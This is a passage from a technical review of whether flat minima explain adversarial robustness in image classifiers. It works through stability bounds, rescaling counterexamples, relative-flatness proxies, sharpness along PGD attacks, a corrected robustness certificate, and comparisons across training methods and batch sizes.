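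An appendix to *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, still uses this framework and assumes a bounded loss that is smooth except for jumps of limited size. *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (ICLR 2025) avoids such assumptions about the robust loss and derives its bounds from how strongly the attack magnifies small differences. It attributes robust overfitting under PGD to the sign function in the attack step. If a gradient component changes from 0.001 to −0.001, the sign function makes the attack move that pixel value a full step in the opposite direction.

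### Curvature at the start of training

Flatness of the final minimum plays no part in the bounds of Xing and Xiao and their colleagues. Curvature comes in only as an upper limit over all weights, which restricts the learning rate. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, replaced this global limit by quantities that depend on the data: the robust loss at the initial weights, the variance of the gradients, and the average size of the Hessian at the initial weights. For a single pass through the data with learning rate $c/t$, their bound on the gap is

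$$\frac{1+\frac{1}{c\gamma}}{n}\,\big(2cG^2+nc\eta G\big)^{\frac{1}{1+c\gamma}}\,(RT)^{\frac{c\gamma}{1+c\gamma}} ,$$

where $R$ is the expected held-out robust loss at the end and $\gamma$ rises with the initial curvature, up to the old global limit.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a smaller $\gamma$ makes training more stable, and they recommend starting from weights with low curvature. The formula supports this less clearly than they suggest. Their limit on the learning rate keeps $c\gamma$ below $1/(4\ln T)$, so the power of $T$ cannot exceed $e^{1/4}\approx1.28$, while the leading factor $1+1/c\gamma$ grows as $\gamma$ falls. Even if the advice is sound, it is about curvature at the start of training, and the flat-minimum hypothesis is about curvature at the end.

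Wang and colleagues did not test the role of curvature in their main experiments. They trained ResNet-18 networks at attack limits from 0 to 8/255 and found that the robust gap widened as the limit increased. They also poisoned the data, altering the images slightly so that networks trained on them would lose robustness. Stronger poisoning of CIFAR-100 both narrowed the robust gap on the poisoned data and lowered robust test accuracy.

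## Counterexamples: rescaled networks and flat networks that are easily attacked

A PAC-Bayes bound limits how badly a flat solution can generalise, but a sharp solution may generalise just as well. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*, showed that one can make the curvature at a minimum arbitrarily large without changing any prediction. There are also counterexamples for robustness, in which a network has almost no curvature by a published measure but is still easy to attack.

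### One function, many curvatures

Two weights are enough for the argument. Let the network compute

$$f(x)=w_2\max(0,\,w_1x),$$

where $\max(0,\cdot)$ is the ReLU, the standard nonlinearity in image classifiers. Multiplying $w_1$ by a positive number and dividing $w_2$ by the same number leaves the output unchanged for every $x$. With one training example, $x=y=1$, and the loss $\tfrac12(f(1)-1)^2$, all positive weights with $w_1w_2=1$ fit perfectly. The Hessian at such a point is

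$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $w_1^2+w_2^2$. At the weights $(1,1)$ the largest eigenvalue is 2, and at $(10,\,0.1)$ it is 100.01. Both networks compute $\max(0,x)$, so no test set could tell them apart. A deep ReLU network has the same freedom between consecutive layers, provided one rescales the biases too.

This refutes the idea that a large eigenvalue by itself means poor generalisation. Flatness may still matter, because one can measure it in a way that cancels the rescaling. For example, if both weights grow by 10%, their product becomes 1.21, and the loss rises by $\tfrac12\cdot0.21^2\approx0.022$ at both $(1,1)$ and $(10,\,0.1)$. Adding 0.1 to both weights instead raises the loss by 0.022 at the first point and by 0.52 at the second.

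Stutz and colleagues answer Dinh and colleagues this way, which is why they limit weight changes relative to each layer's norm. The older box that Keskar and colleagues searched is only partly relative, since it allows each weight to change by up to $\rho(|w_j|+1)$. With $\rho=0.1$, the worst rise in that box is about 0.10 at $(1,1)$ and 0.89 at $(10,\,0.1)$.

Stutz and colleagues also tested rescaling on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, whose robust loss had a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 1990. Doubling the weights reduced this to 505 and halving them raised it to 7936, without affecting robustness. Both changes are by a factor of about four, as expected, because if $L(sw)=L(w)$ for every $w$, differentiating twice gives $H(sw)=H(w)/s^2$. A training method that only shrinks the weights of such a network therefore makes it look sharper by this measure. When they plotted the robust loss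 along directions normalised to each layer's size, the curves of the three networks coincided. They also found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness, although an earlier paper had linked large eigenvalues to poor robustness.

Limiting weight changes relative to each layer's norm removes the effect of rescaling whole layers, but not of rescaling single neurons. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons with input weights $(1,1)$ and output weights $(0.5,\,0.5)$, again fitted to $x=y=1$. The worst change of up to 10% of each layer's norm raises the loss by 0.022. Multiplying the first neuron's input weight by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function the same, but increases the first layer's norm from 1.4 to about 10. The change allowed in that layer grows in proportion. Nearly all of it can go to the second neuron's input weight, which doubles, and the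 loss can rise by at least 0.52. It is unclear whether trained networks differ enough in how their neurons are scaled for this to matter.

### Relative flatness

Henning Petzka and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, multiplied the curvature for a single layer by the size of its weights instead of scaling the neighbourhood. In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to $w_2$ is $w_1^2$, and multiplying it by $w_2^2$ gives 1 for both sets of weights. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026) summarise the theory in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*. In their summary, the theory splits the network into a feature extractor and a final part, and links generalisation to how well the final part tolerates changes in the features. It assumes that nearby features have the same label.

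For the last layer of a classifier there is a closed form. Let $h$ be the feature vector of an image, $v_j$ the weight vector of class $j$, and $p_j$ the probability that the network gives that class. The scores are $v_j\cdot h$. Relative flatness for one image is then

$$\kappa_{\mathrm{exact}}=\|h\|^2\sum_jp_j\Big\|v_j-\sum_ip_iv_i\Big\|^2 ,$$

the squared length of the features times the variance of the class vectors under the predicted probabilities. A common proxy for it is an upper bound that multiplies the trace of the Hessian by the squared norm of all the class vectors together, $\|V\|^2$:

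$$\kappa=\|V\|^2\,\|h\|^2\sum_jp_j(1-p_j).$$

Low values of both mean a flat surface, so researchers often call the proxy relative sharpness.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a way to change the weights that alters the proxy but not the network's predictions. Adding one vector $u$ to every class vector raises all scores by the same amount, $u\cdot h$. Class probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so they stay the same. The variance in $\kappa_{\mathrm{exact}}$ also stays the same, but the proxy's $\|V\|^2$ grows without limit as $u$ gets longer. For example, with a single feature of value 1 and three classes with weights 2, 0 and −2, $\kappa_{\mathrm{exact}}$ is 0.63 and the proxy is 1.88. Adding 10 to each weight leaves $\kappa_{\mathrm{exact}}$ at 0.63 and raises the proxy to 72.3.

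Subtracting the mean class vector from every class vector before computing the norm fixes this, and gives the smallest value the proxy can take for that classifier. The correction is small for networks stored in the usual way. In five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected proxy started 10 to 12% above the corrected one, and weight decay narrowed the gap. But setting one class vector to zero, a common convention in statistics, doubles the proxy on average.

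The defect matters more when the proxy is used as a training objective, as in a study by Han and colleagues (2025) of grokking, the late onset of generalisation. Opazo took 45 pairs of networks with the same predictions, one of each pair shifted so that its proxy was 100 times larger. After a single training step on an objective that included the proxy, the predictions differed in every pair. With the corrected proxy, they still matched to within rounding error. However, the corrected proxy is still inaccurate, as it was more than 100 times $\kappa_{\mathrm{exact}}$ on small networks trained for modular addition.

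### Sharpness along an attack

Whether flat weights make a network hard to attack is a separate question, because an attack changes the image, not the weights. To study it, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the ordinary way. They then attacked test images with ten steps of PGD at the usual limit of 8/255, and computed the proxy $\kappa$ at the perturbed image after every step.

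On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step of the attack and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising and then levelled off. On CIFAR-100, the clean images already lay in sharp regions, but the attack again ended in a very flat one. Walter and colleagues call these flat regions of wrong answers "uncanny valleys".

The formula for $\kappa$ explains this. Its last factor, $\sum_jp_j(1-p_j)$, measures how undecided the network is. It is 0.5 on the boundary between two classes and about 0.02 when the network gives one class a probability of 99%. The formula does not use the true label, so this factor is just as small when the network is equally confident of the wrong class. An attack moves the image across the boundary, where $\kappa$ peaks, into a region where the network is confident of the wrong class and $\kappa$ falls again. The defect that Opazo found does not affect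 this result, because the class vectors stay fixed during an attack and a common shift only multiplies the whole curve by a constant.

Adversarial training delays the descent into flat regions. Walter and colleagues trained a wide residual network at limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked it with 20 steps at 12/255. In networks trained at limits below 4/255, sharpness still rose and then fell, but it peaked later. For networks trained at limits above 5/255, the attacked images were still in sharp regions when the attack ended. An attack with 50 steps at 24/255 moved the images into flat regions for these networks too. Because 24/255 is three times the usual limit, the valley is less relevant to a strongly trained network under the standard test than to an undefended one.

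The valley is also flat only in a restricted sense, because $\kappa$ covers a single layer. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, argue that the last layer is enough, since in a ReLU network the Hessian block of every earlier layer inherits its curvature from the last one. If the curvature at the output vanishes, all these blocks vanish. But the full Hessian also contains mixed derivatives between layers, and these depend on the gradient of the loss, which is large where the network is confidently wrong. The two-weight network, used as a classifier with score $z=f(1)$ and loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, has this property:

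| Weights | Score | Second derivative, either weight | Mixed derivative | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(3,\,3)$, confidently right | 9 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.0021 |
| $(3,\,-3)$, confidently wrong | −9 | 0.0011 | −1.0010 | 1.0021 |

The trace and each layer's own curvature are the same in both rows. Only the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian differs between the right answer and the wrong one, by a factor of almost 500. The valleys are therefore good evidence against using last-layer sharpness as a sign of correctness, but they provide less evidence about measures that change all the weights together.

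### Making a network flatter without changing its decisions

In their second paper, Walter and colleagues wanted to change only the sharpness of a trained network, so they multiplied its last-layer weights by a factor between 0.25 and 50. A larger factor raises the network's confidence and so lowers its sharpness. Training with SAM was unsuitable because it changes the whole network, although Zhang, He and colleagues found that SAM can improve robustness without adversarial training.

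Walter and colleagues attacked the original network, trained in the ordinary way, with 25 very small steps, and evaluated the scaled copies on the same sequence of images. The attack was weak, and the original network still classified 90.33% of the images correctly. With large scaling factors, the loss barely rose between the clean and the final image for most images. During a single attack, the loss of the network scaled by 50 stayed almost constant, then rose sharply at a certain step. The flat stretch was wider for images with lower sharpness at the clean image. They take this to confirm that flatness protects an image locally, within a radius too small to prevent misclassification.

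The experiment also supports the stronger conclusion that the flat stretch in the loss does not show where the decision changes. Scaling the last layer's weights and any biases by the same factor leaves every decision unchanged, so all the copies have the same robust error. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 5 points. Doubling the last layer makes the lead 10 and cuts $\kappa$ by a factor of 37, but the same perturbations change the network's decision.

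Doubling the last layer can instead increase the average-case sharpness measure that Stutz and colleagues use. Suppose that random weight changes turn the lead of 5 into −5 half of the time and into 15 the other half. The loss then rises by 2.5 on average. If the last layer is twice as large, the same relative changes produce leads of −10 and 30, and the loss rises by 5.0 on average. The doubled network is therefore much flatter by one measure and twice as sharp by another, although its robust error is the same. Using relative neighbourhoods does not prevent this, because doubling the last layer changes the probabilities and therefore the loss.

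### A robustness certificate and its missing term

Walter and colleagues also tried to prove that flatness gives some protection. A certificate is a radius around an image within which the loss provably rises by no more than a chosen amount. Theirs depends on turning a change of the image into a change of the weights. Suppose that moving the image by a distance $r$ moves its feature vector by at most $\Lambda r$, and that every feature vector has a length of at least $h_0$. The new features are then $h+\Delta Ah$, where $A$ is a rotation or reflection and $\Delta$ is at most $\Lambda r/h_0$. Since

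$$V(h+\Delta Ah)=(V+\Delta VA)h,$$

the attacked image gets the same scores as the clean image would get from a network with slightly different last-layer weights. Expanding the loss $\ell$ in $\Delta$ gives

$$|\text{change in loss}|\le\Delta\,\|V\|\,\|\nabla_V\ell\|+\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa+\text{remainder}.$$

At a minimum, Walter and colleagues set the gradient to zero. With $k$ classes, $m$ features and images no longer than 1, they bound the remainder and obtain

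$$\text{rise in loss}\le\frac12\Big(\frac{\Lambda r}{h_0}\Big)^2\kappa+\frac{km\,\Lambda^6}{24}\Big(\frac{r}{h_0}\Big)^3 .$$

Even taken at face value, the bound is weak, because the remainder limits the radius in a perfectly flat network ($\kappa=0$) too. For ten classes, 512 features, $h_0=1$ and a tolerated rise of 1, the radius is 0.17 if $\Lambda=1$ and only 0.0017 if $\Lambda=10$. No one can compute $\Lambda$ exactly for a large network. Walter and colleagues say they did not intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

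Opazo showed that the certificate is also wrong. Training to a minimum makes the average gradient over the dataset zero, but an attack targets one image, whose own gradient need not be zero. With the cross-entropy loss and finite weights, that gradient is always nonzero unless the feature vector is zero, because raising the correct class's score always lowers the loss further.

His counterexample is a training set with the same input, $x=1$, three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The features are the input itself. The optimal prediction gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which the class weights $(0,\ln2)$ achieve. The two examples with label 1 each push the score difference up by 1/3, and the third pushes it down by 2/3, so the average gradient is zero although none of the three gradients is. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss for label 1 by 0.00232, more than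 210 times the formula's bound of 0.0000110. For a tolerated rise of 0.0001, the formula certifies a radius of 0.030, but moving the input a third of that distance raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

With two classes, the dropped gradient term still dominates for small perturbations, even in a network that has fitted its training data almost perfectly. If $p$ is the probability the network gives the correct label, the gradient is proportional to $1-p$ and $\kappa$ to $p(1-p)$, so both vanish at the same rate as $p$ approaches 1.

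Opazo measured the effect on five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images. He changed each feature vector in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For changes of up to 0.3% of the vector's length, the loss rose by more than the term in $\kappa$ for every network and every image. At 0.1%, the median size of the dropped term was 10.6 times the term in $\kappa$, and at 1% the two were about equal. These tests show that the omission matters in trained networks, but they do not measure how easily an attacker could exploit it, because they perturb features rather than images.

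His repair keeps the gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and $D$ the largest distance between two class vectors. For any change $d$ of the features,

$$\text{rise in loss}\le\|g\|\,\|d\|+\frac{D^2}{8}\|d\|^2 .$$

The second term works because the curvature in feature space is the variance of the class vectors in some direction, and a variance is at most a quarter of the squared range. Dividing the resulting radius by $\Lambda$ gives a certificate for images. In the counterexample, the bound matches the true rise of 0.00232 to three digits, and the certified radius shrinks from 0.030 to 0.00043. On the ResNets, the repaired bound held in every test. It was nearly exact for tiny changes, but typically 38 times too large for changes of 1% of the feature length.

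The repaired bound no longer contains $\kappa$. It depends on the gradient at the image and on a fixed curvature limit set by the class vectors alone. A flatter minimum in the sense of Petzka and colleagues therefore does not give a larger certificate unless it also has a smaller gradient or closer class vectors. The expansion that includes the gradient is not in dispute, so flatness can still limit the second-order part of the rise in loss, but for small perturbations this matters less than the first-order part.

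### Flat around the training images and steep elsewhere

A certificate of this kind also applies only to the images at which someone has computed it. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe how a classifier can protect its training images and hardly any others. They assume that images of two classes lie more than twice the attack limit apart, and that a network of moderate size can classify clean images well but is vulnerable to attack. From it they construct a second classifier:

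- Within the attack limit of a training image, it returns that image's label.
- Everywhere else, it returns the answer of the vulnerable network.

The new classifier has no robust error on the training set. On new images, its clean error is almost zero but its robust error is high. A ReLU network can approximate it with extra parameters roughly proportional to the number of training images times the number of pixel values. In the worst case, a classifier that is robust on new images needs a number of parameters exponential in the number of pixel values.

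Such a classifier can exist without training finding it. Li and Li proved that adversarial training does find one in a simplified setting, where each image contains one informative patch among patches of noise and the attacker can alter only the informative one. A two-layer network partly learns the informative patch and then memorises the noise in each training image. In a simulation with 20 training images, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on those images. On new images, it had 98.5% clean accuracy but only 17.5% robust accuracy.

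Flatness in this work refers to the input and not to the weights. For one image, Li and Li measure the largest input gradient within the attack limit,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x+\delta;w),y)\|_1 ,$$

with small values meaning flat. They call the average over training images local flatness and the average over the whole data distribution global flatness. In a ResNet trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, the loss was flat around training images up to the training limit and very steep beyond it. As training went on, the gradients within the limit shrank around training images and grew around test images. The robust generalisation gap widened at the same time.

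Li and Li support this with a bound that limits the robust gap by a multiple of

$$N^{-1/(D_x+2)}\times\text{global flatness},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images and $D_x$ the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, with $N=50{,}000$ and $D_x=3{,}072$, the first factor is 0.996, and doubling the training set lowers it by about 0.02%. So the bound gives almost no credit for more data. They also present a lower bound as one on the robust generalisation gap, but it concerns the difference between robust and clean loss on new images, which input gradients determine to first order anyway.

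The constructed classifier is specified only as a function, which does not determine how flat the network is in its weights. The rescaling argument shows that networks computing the same function can have very different curvatures. Flatness in the inputs may even conflict with flatness in the weights, since Walter and colleagues report that Kanai and colleagues (2023) concluded that smoothing the loss with respect to the input makes it less flat with respect to the weights.

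## Flatness measured during training and across training methods

Rescaling can make a network sharp or flat without changing its predictions, but training may still tend to produce networks that are both flat and robust. Stutz and colleagues looked for this pattern in more than 70 adversarially trained networks and found that flatter networks had clearly lower robust loss. Flatness was less strongly related to robust error, and much of that relation seems to reflect how far each method had overfitted by the end of training.

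### Sharpness during a single run

Stutz and colleagues trained their baseline ResNet-18 with batches of 128 images and a seven-step PGD attack. The learning rate started at 0.05 and fell by a factor of ten after epochs 60, 90 and 120 of 150. They measured robustness and flatness on 1,000 test images and used 500 others to pick the epoch for early stopping.

The best epoch was the 60th, and robust overfitting began shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. Average-case and worst-case sharpness then rose along with the robust loss on test images. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian also rose, even though Stutz and colleagues computed it on the clean loss. Three methods that largely avoid robust overfitting also avoided the rise in sharpness: AWP, training with extra unlabelled images, and training with a second task of recognising how far an image has been rotated.

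This is what the flat-minimum hypothesis predicts, but one run is weak evidence for it. After epoch 60 the learning rate is lower, the network fits its training images better, and it becomes more confident. Any quantity that drifts upwards over those 90 epochs will correlate with the test loss. The training loss was also still falling at epoch 60, so the weights had not yet reached a minimum, although Stutz and colleagues describe early stopping as a way of finding flatter minima.

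### Nineteen methods compared

Comparing networks across training methods avoids the problem of drift, because each network contributes one point. Across all the networks Stutz and colleagues compared, average-case flatness had a correlation of 0.85 with robust loss and a rank correlation of 0.87. For worst-case flatness the correlation was only 0.54. For average-case flatness of the clean loss it was 0.27, so flatness has to be measured on the robust loss. When they measured flatness on training images, it still predicted robust loss on test images, but with more scatter.

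The main paper and its supplement give different radii for the worst-case numbers. The main paper allows weight changes of up to 0.00075 of each layer's norm, but *Supplementary Material for Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, by Stutz, Hein and Schiele, gives the main paper's setting as 0.003. The baseline's value of 6.48 fits the larger radius, since the plots for 0.00075 only go up to about 0.4. The measure is also noisy, and retraining the baseline changed its worst-case value from 6.49 to 5.1.

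The main table covers 19 methods, and these eleven show the range:

| Method | Training robust error | Test robust error | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness | Test robust error with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
| AutoAugment | 47.9% | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5% |
| AWP | 43.1% | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| Weight clipping | 39.0% | 56.5% | 0.41 | 4.57 | 56.5% |
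| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
| Self-supervision | 45.0% | 57.1% | 0.33 | 2.63 | 56.8% |
| Entropy-SGD | 46.1% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| SiLU activation | 5.6% | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7% |
| Weight averaging | 10.0% | 60.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | 53.0% |
| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 61.2% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Baseline | 10.7% | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |

AutoAugment is a strong form of data augmentation, and label smoothing trains the network to be slightly less than fully confident in the correct label. Self-supervision here uses the rotation task. Weight clipping keeps every weight within ±0.005, while Entropy-SGD explicitly searches for wide regions of low loss. SiLU is a smooth replacement for the ReLU.

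The method with unlabelled images is very flat and by far the most robust. But it also trains on more images than the others, which could by itself improve robustness. Entropy-SGD is the flattest of all, yet its robust error is almost ten points higher.

The correlation of 0.85 is for robust loss, which can fall without a similar fall in robust error. Label smoothing reduced robust loss from about 3.9 to 2.1, but robust error only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Across all their networks, Stutz and colleagues found that robust loss is only weakly related to robust error when the loss is above 2.3, the loss from assigning every class equal probability.

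To see how the error behaves, we can rank all 19 methods by average-case flatness and compare that ranking with their rankings on four other quantities. Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. A positive value here means flatter networks tend to have less of the quantity.

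| Quantity | Kendall's tau with average-case flatness |
|---|---|
| Robust generalisation gap | 0.68 |
| Test robust error at the end of training | 0.49 |
| Test robust error at the best epoch | −0.11 |
| Training robust error | −0.70 |

The evidence therefore supports the claim about the generalisation gap better than the claim about error, probably because flatter networks fit their training images considerably worse (last row). Stutz and colleagues note that the robust methods mostly work by preventing convergence on the training set.

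The figure of 0.49 also comes almost entirely from the difference between two groups. The ten flattest methods are also the ten with the lowest robust error. Within that group, tau is 0.07. Among the other nine methods it is −0.29, so the flatter ones have, if anything, slightly more error. A narrower range weakens any correlation, and ten methods is a small sample, but the table contains no evidence that making an already fairly flat network flatter would reduce robust error. The methods in the better group also mostly fit the training data less closely. All of them except TRADES end with a training robust error of at least 30%, while no method in the worse group exceeds 21%.

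Nineteen methods, mostly with one run each, provide limited evidence. Kim and colleagues (2023) later examined more than a thousand networks. The choice of data, target and radius also affects such correlations.

### The same methods at their best epoch

By default, Stutz and colleagues compared networks at the end of training, after robust overfitting had raised their robust error. The last column of their table gives the results when each method is stopped at its best epoch instead. The baseline's robust error falls from 62.8% to 54.6%, which is lower than that of Entropy-SGD (56.9%), self-supervision (56.8%) and weight clipping (56.5%). At the end of training, those three methods had far flatter weights than the baseline and robust error four to six points lower.

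The sampling error on 1,000 images is about 1.6 percentage points, from

$$\sqrt{0.55\times0.45/1000}\approx0.016 .$$

So a two-point lead doesn't prove that the baseline is better. The uncertainty in the difference is probably somewhat smaller than for two independent samples, because the networks are tested on the same images and will share many mistakes. Still, the large advantage that the flat methods have at the end of training is gone.

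Weight averaging produces a final network that is slightly sharper than the baseline on the average-case measure, at 1.28, although researchers usually expect averaging to find wider minima. With early stopping, it has the lowest robust error of any method that uses no extra images, 53.0%. Stutz and colleagues sorted the methods into good, average and poor robustness by their final error. After early stopping, the poor group has a lower mean error than the average group, 54.4% compared with 56.0%.

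The table lists flatness only for the final weights, so the tau of −0.11 does not show whether flatness and error are related at the best epoch. According to the paper's plots, early stopping improved both flatness and robustness in every method it helped. The numbers do show that the sharpness of the final weights is a poor guide to how well a method can perform with early stopping.

Stutz and colleagues also measured eight published networks from RobustBench, all trained with early stopping. They saw the results as confirmation that flatness goes with robustness, because the eight are both flatter and more robust than the team's own networks. Among the eight, however, the sharper networks tend to be more robust. Tau is −0.69 between sharpness and robust loss, and −0.47 between sharpness and robust error. The network with the lowest robust error, 40.8%, is also the sharpest, at 0.70.

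The flattest network, at 0.08, shows how confidence can distort the measure. It misclassifies only 14.9% of clean test images, but its clean loss is 1.84, not far below the 2.30 it would have if it gave every class equal probability. When a network's predictions have such low confidence, random weight changes can hardly raise its loss. The eight networks also differ in architecture and training data, so this reversal may not hold more widely.

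### Sharper networks with lower robust error

Changing one training setting at a time gives a cleaner comparison. In the full results of Stutz and colleagues, batch size is the most instructive setting:

| Batch size | Test robust error | Average-case flatness | Worst-case flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.2% | 1.55 | 12.27 |
| 16 | 59.0% | 1.41 | 11.39 |
| 64 | 61.1% | 1.14 | 5.96 |
| 128 (baseline) | 62.8% | 1.22 | 6.49 |
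| 256 | 63.3% | 1.35 | 8.33 |
| 512 | 63.5% | 1.92 | 16.22 |

When the batch size increases above 128, the networks get sharper and slightly less robust, as the hypothesis predicts. They also get sharper when it decreases from 128 to 8, but the robust error falls by 4.6 points. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is consistent with the other two measures here, at 3,132 for batches of 8 and 1,990 for the baseline.

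The network trained with a constant learning rate of 0.05 is a counterexample of the opposite kind. It is much flatter than the baseline on both measures, with an average-case flatness of 0.44 and a worst-case flatness of 0.90, but its robust error is 62.9%. AWP at a tenth of its best strength has a robust error of 58.7%, although its worst-case value is 13.8, about twice the baseline's.

Stutz and colleagues knew of one exception to their trend, weight clipping. When they tightened the limit on the weights from 0.01 to 0.005, robust error fell from 59.6% to 56.5% even though average-case flatness got worse, from 0.26 to 0.41. Worst-case flatness improved, and they concluded that a method needs at least one of the two kinds of flatness. This claim is harder to refute, because only a network that is sharp on both measures counts against it. But the network trained with batches of 8 is sharper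 than the baseline on both measures and is also more robust.

Stutz and colleagues found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness. The values they list for nine training methods range from 389 for self-supervision to 5,773 for Entropy-SGD, which is the sharpest network by this measure but the flattest by the average-case measure. Ranking the nine methods by largest eigenvalue and by robust error gives a tau of 0.33, a weak trend in the expected direction that could easily arise by chance with so few methods.

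Earlier researchers had already disagreed about the effect of batch size. Yao and colleagues (2018) reported that large batches lead to a larger top eigenvalue and less robustness. Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam (2019), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, repeated their experiments and saw the same trends, though with different accuracies. They also found an exception in a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images. At a fixed learning rate of 0.01, larger batches still gave a larger top eigenvalue but higher accuracy under both single-step and multi-step attacks.

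As in the previous table, the sharper networks were more robust, but here they came from larger batches instead of smaller ones. Kamath and colleagues trained only on clean images, so their results are limited evidence about adversarial training. They also found that the top eigenvalue and the accuracy under attack hardly varied with batch size when they raised the learning rate in proportion to it. The ratio of learning rate to batch size largely determines how noisy SGD is. The results at a fixed learning rate may therefore reflect either less noise or fewer updates, the same two competing explanations as for the Keskar results.

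### Sharpness that falls during adversarial training

The rise in sharpness during long adversarial training does not appear in every set-up. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, found almost the reverse. They used gradient descent on the whole training set at once, with a constant learning rate, and tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

In ordinary training, this eigenvalue has a well-known pattern called the edge of stability. Consider a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$ with a single weight. A step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to

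$$(1-\eta\lambda)\,w .$$

If the curvature $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weight moves further from it. In real networks, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays near that level, which is 400 for a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.005.

Feng and Paudice saw the same initial rise in sharpness under adversarial training, but the sharpness then oscillated with a downward trend and ended far below $2/\eta$. This happened in a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer. It also happened whether the attack limited the change to each pixel value or the total length of the change, and whether it took one step or several. They repeated the experiments on images of house numbers and with training sets of different sizes.

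The attack produces new images at every step, so the loss surface keeps changing, but this alone does not explain why the sharpness curve differs from that of ordinary training. In one test, the convolutional network was trained in the ordinary way, but its sharpness was measured on images with small random changes, drawn afresh at every step. The curve still looked like that of ordinary training, so the changes have to be adversarial to produce the difference.

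A model with two weights suggests why. Let the network's output be $b(a+\delta)$, where the correct output is zero and the attacker may choose any $\delta$ between $-c$ and $c$. Feng and Paudice used a loss that is quadratic for small outputs and linear for large ones. In the quadratic part, the robust loss is

$$\max_{|\delta|\le c}\tfrac12 b^2(a+\delta)^2=\tfrac12 b^2(|a|+c)^2 .$$

Without an attack, $c=0$ and the loss is zero wherever $a=0$, for any $b$. The curvature there is $b^2$. Starting from a large $b$, gradient descent keeps overshooting in $a$ until $b^2$ drops just below $2/\eta$. Then $a$ settles at zero, the gradient vanishes, and training stops at the edge of stability.

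With an attack, the loss at $a=0$ is still $\tfrac12b^2c^2$. The only way to remove it is to shrink $b$, so training continues. In the quadratic part, every step multiplies $b$ by

$$1-\eta(|a|+c)^2,$$

and $b$ eventually goes to zero. The curvature that remains is $(|a|+c)^2$, which Feng and Paudice proved to be of the order of $\eta+c^2$. For $\eta=0.005$ and $c=0.03$, that sum is about 0.006, compared with 400 for ordinary training.

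The proof describes the limit of infinite training, and convergence to it can be slow. Once $a$ is close to zero, halving $b$ takes about 150,000 steps at these values. The explanation for the low sharpness is still plausible for real networks. Adversarial training penalises weights that make the output sensitive to the input, and in this model those same weights cause the curvature.

### Reconciling the two results

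Stutz and colleagues saw sharpness rise late in training, while Feng and Paudice saw it fall. Both can be right because their experiments differ in many ways, the most important of which is probably the learning-rate schedule.

With the momentum of 0.9 that Stutz and colleagues used, the stability limit for full-batch training is $3.8/\eta$ rather than $2/\eta$. At their initial learning rate of 0.05, the limit is 76. Their final network had a largest eigenvalue of 1,990, about 26 times that limit. The three cuts in the learning rate raise the limit to 760, then 7,600, then 76,000. The schedule therefore allows much sharper solutions from epoch 60 onwards, which is when robust overfitting begins. The comparison is rough, because the eigenvalue is for the clean loss and random batches change the limit, but a 26-fold gap leaves a wide margin for error.

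Their own run at a constant learning rate supports this explanation, because it ended much flatter than the baseline. But its robust error rose from 58.9% at the best epoch to 62.9% at the end. A constant rate seems to prevent most of the sharpness in both studies, but it does not prevent robust overfitting.

The two teams also measured different things. Feng and Paudice computed curvature on the training images, at the current weights, and held the adversarial images fixed. Stutz and colleagues used test images, changed the weights by up to half of each layer's norm, and ran a new attack after every change. During robust overfitting, a network becomes confidently wrong on many test images, and random weight changes then cause large swings in the loss. This could raise average-case sharpness on test images even while curvature on training images fell. Rescaling affects a raw eigenvalue but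 not the relative measures, and it could also matter for Feng and Paudice's ResNet because that network contains normalisation layers.

The studies also differ in their loss function, with Feng and Paudice using squared error and Stutz and colleagues using cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, curvature on fitted images shrinks as the network becomes more confident, so the two losses may produce different curves even on the same data.

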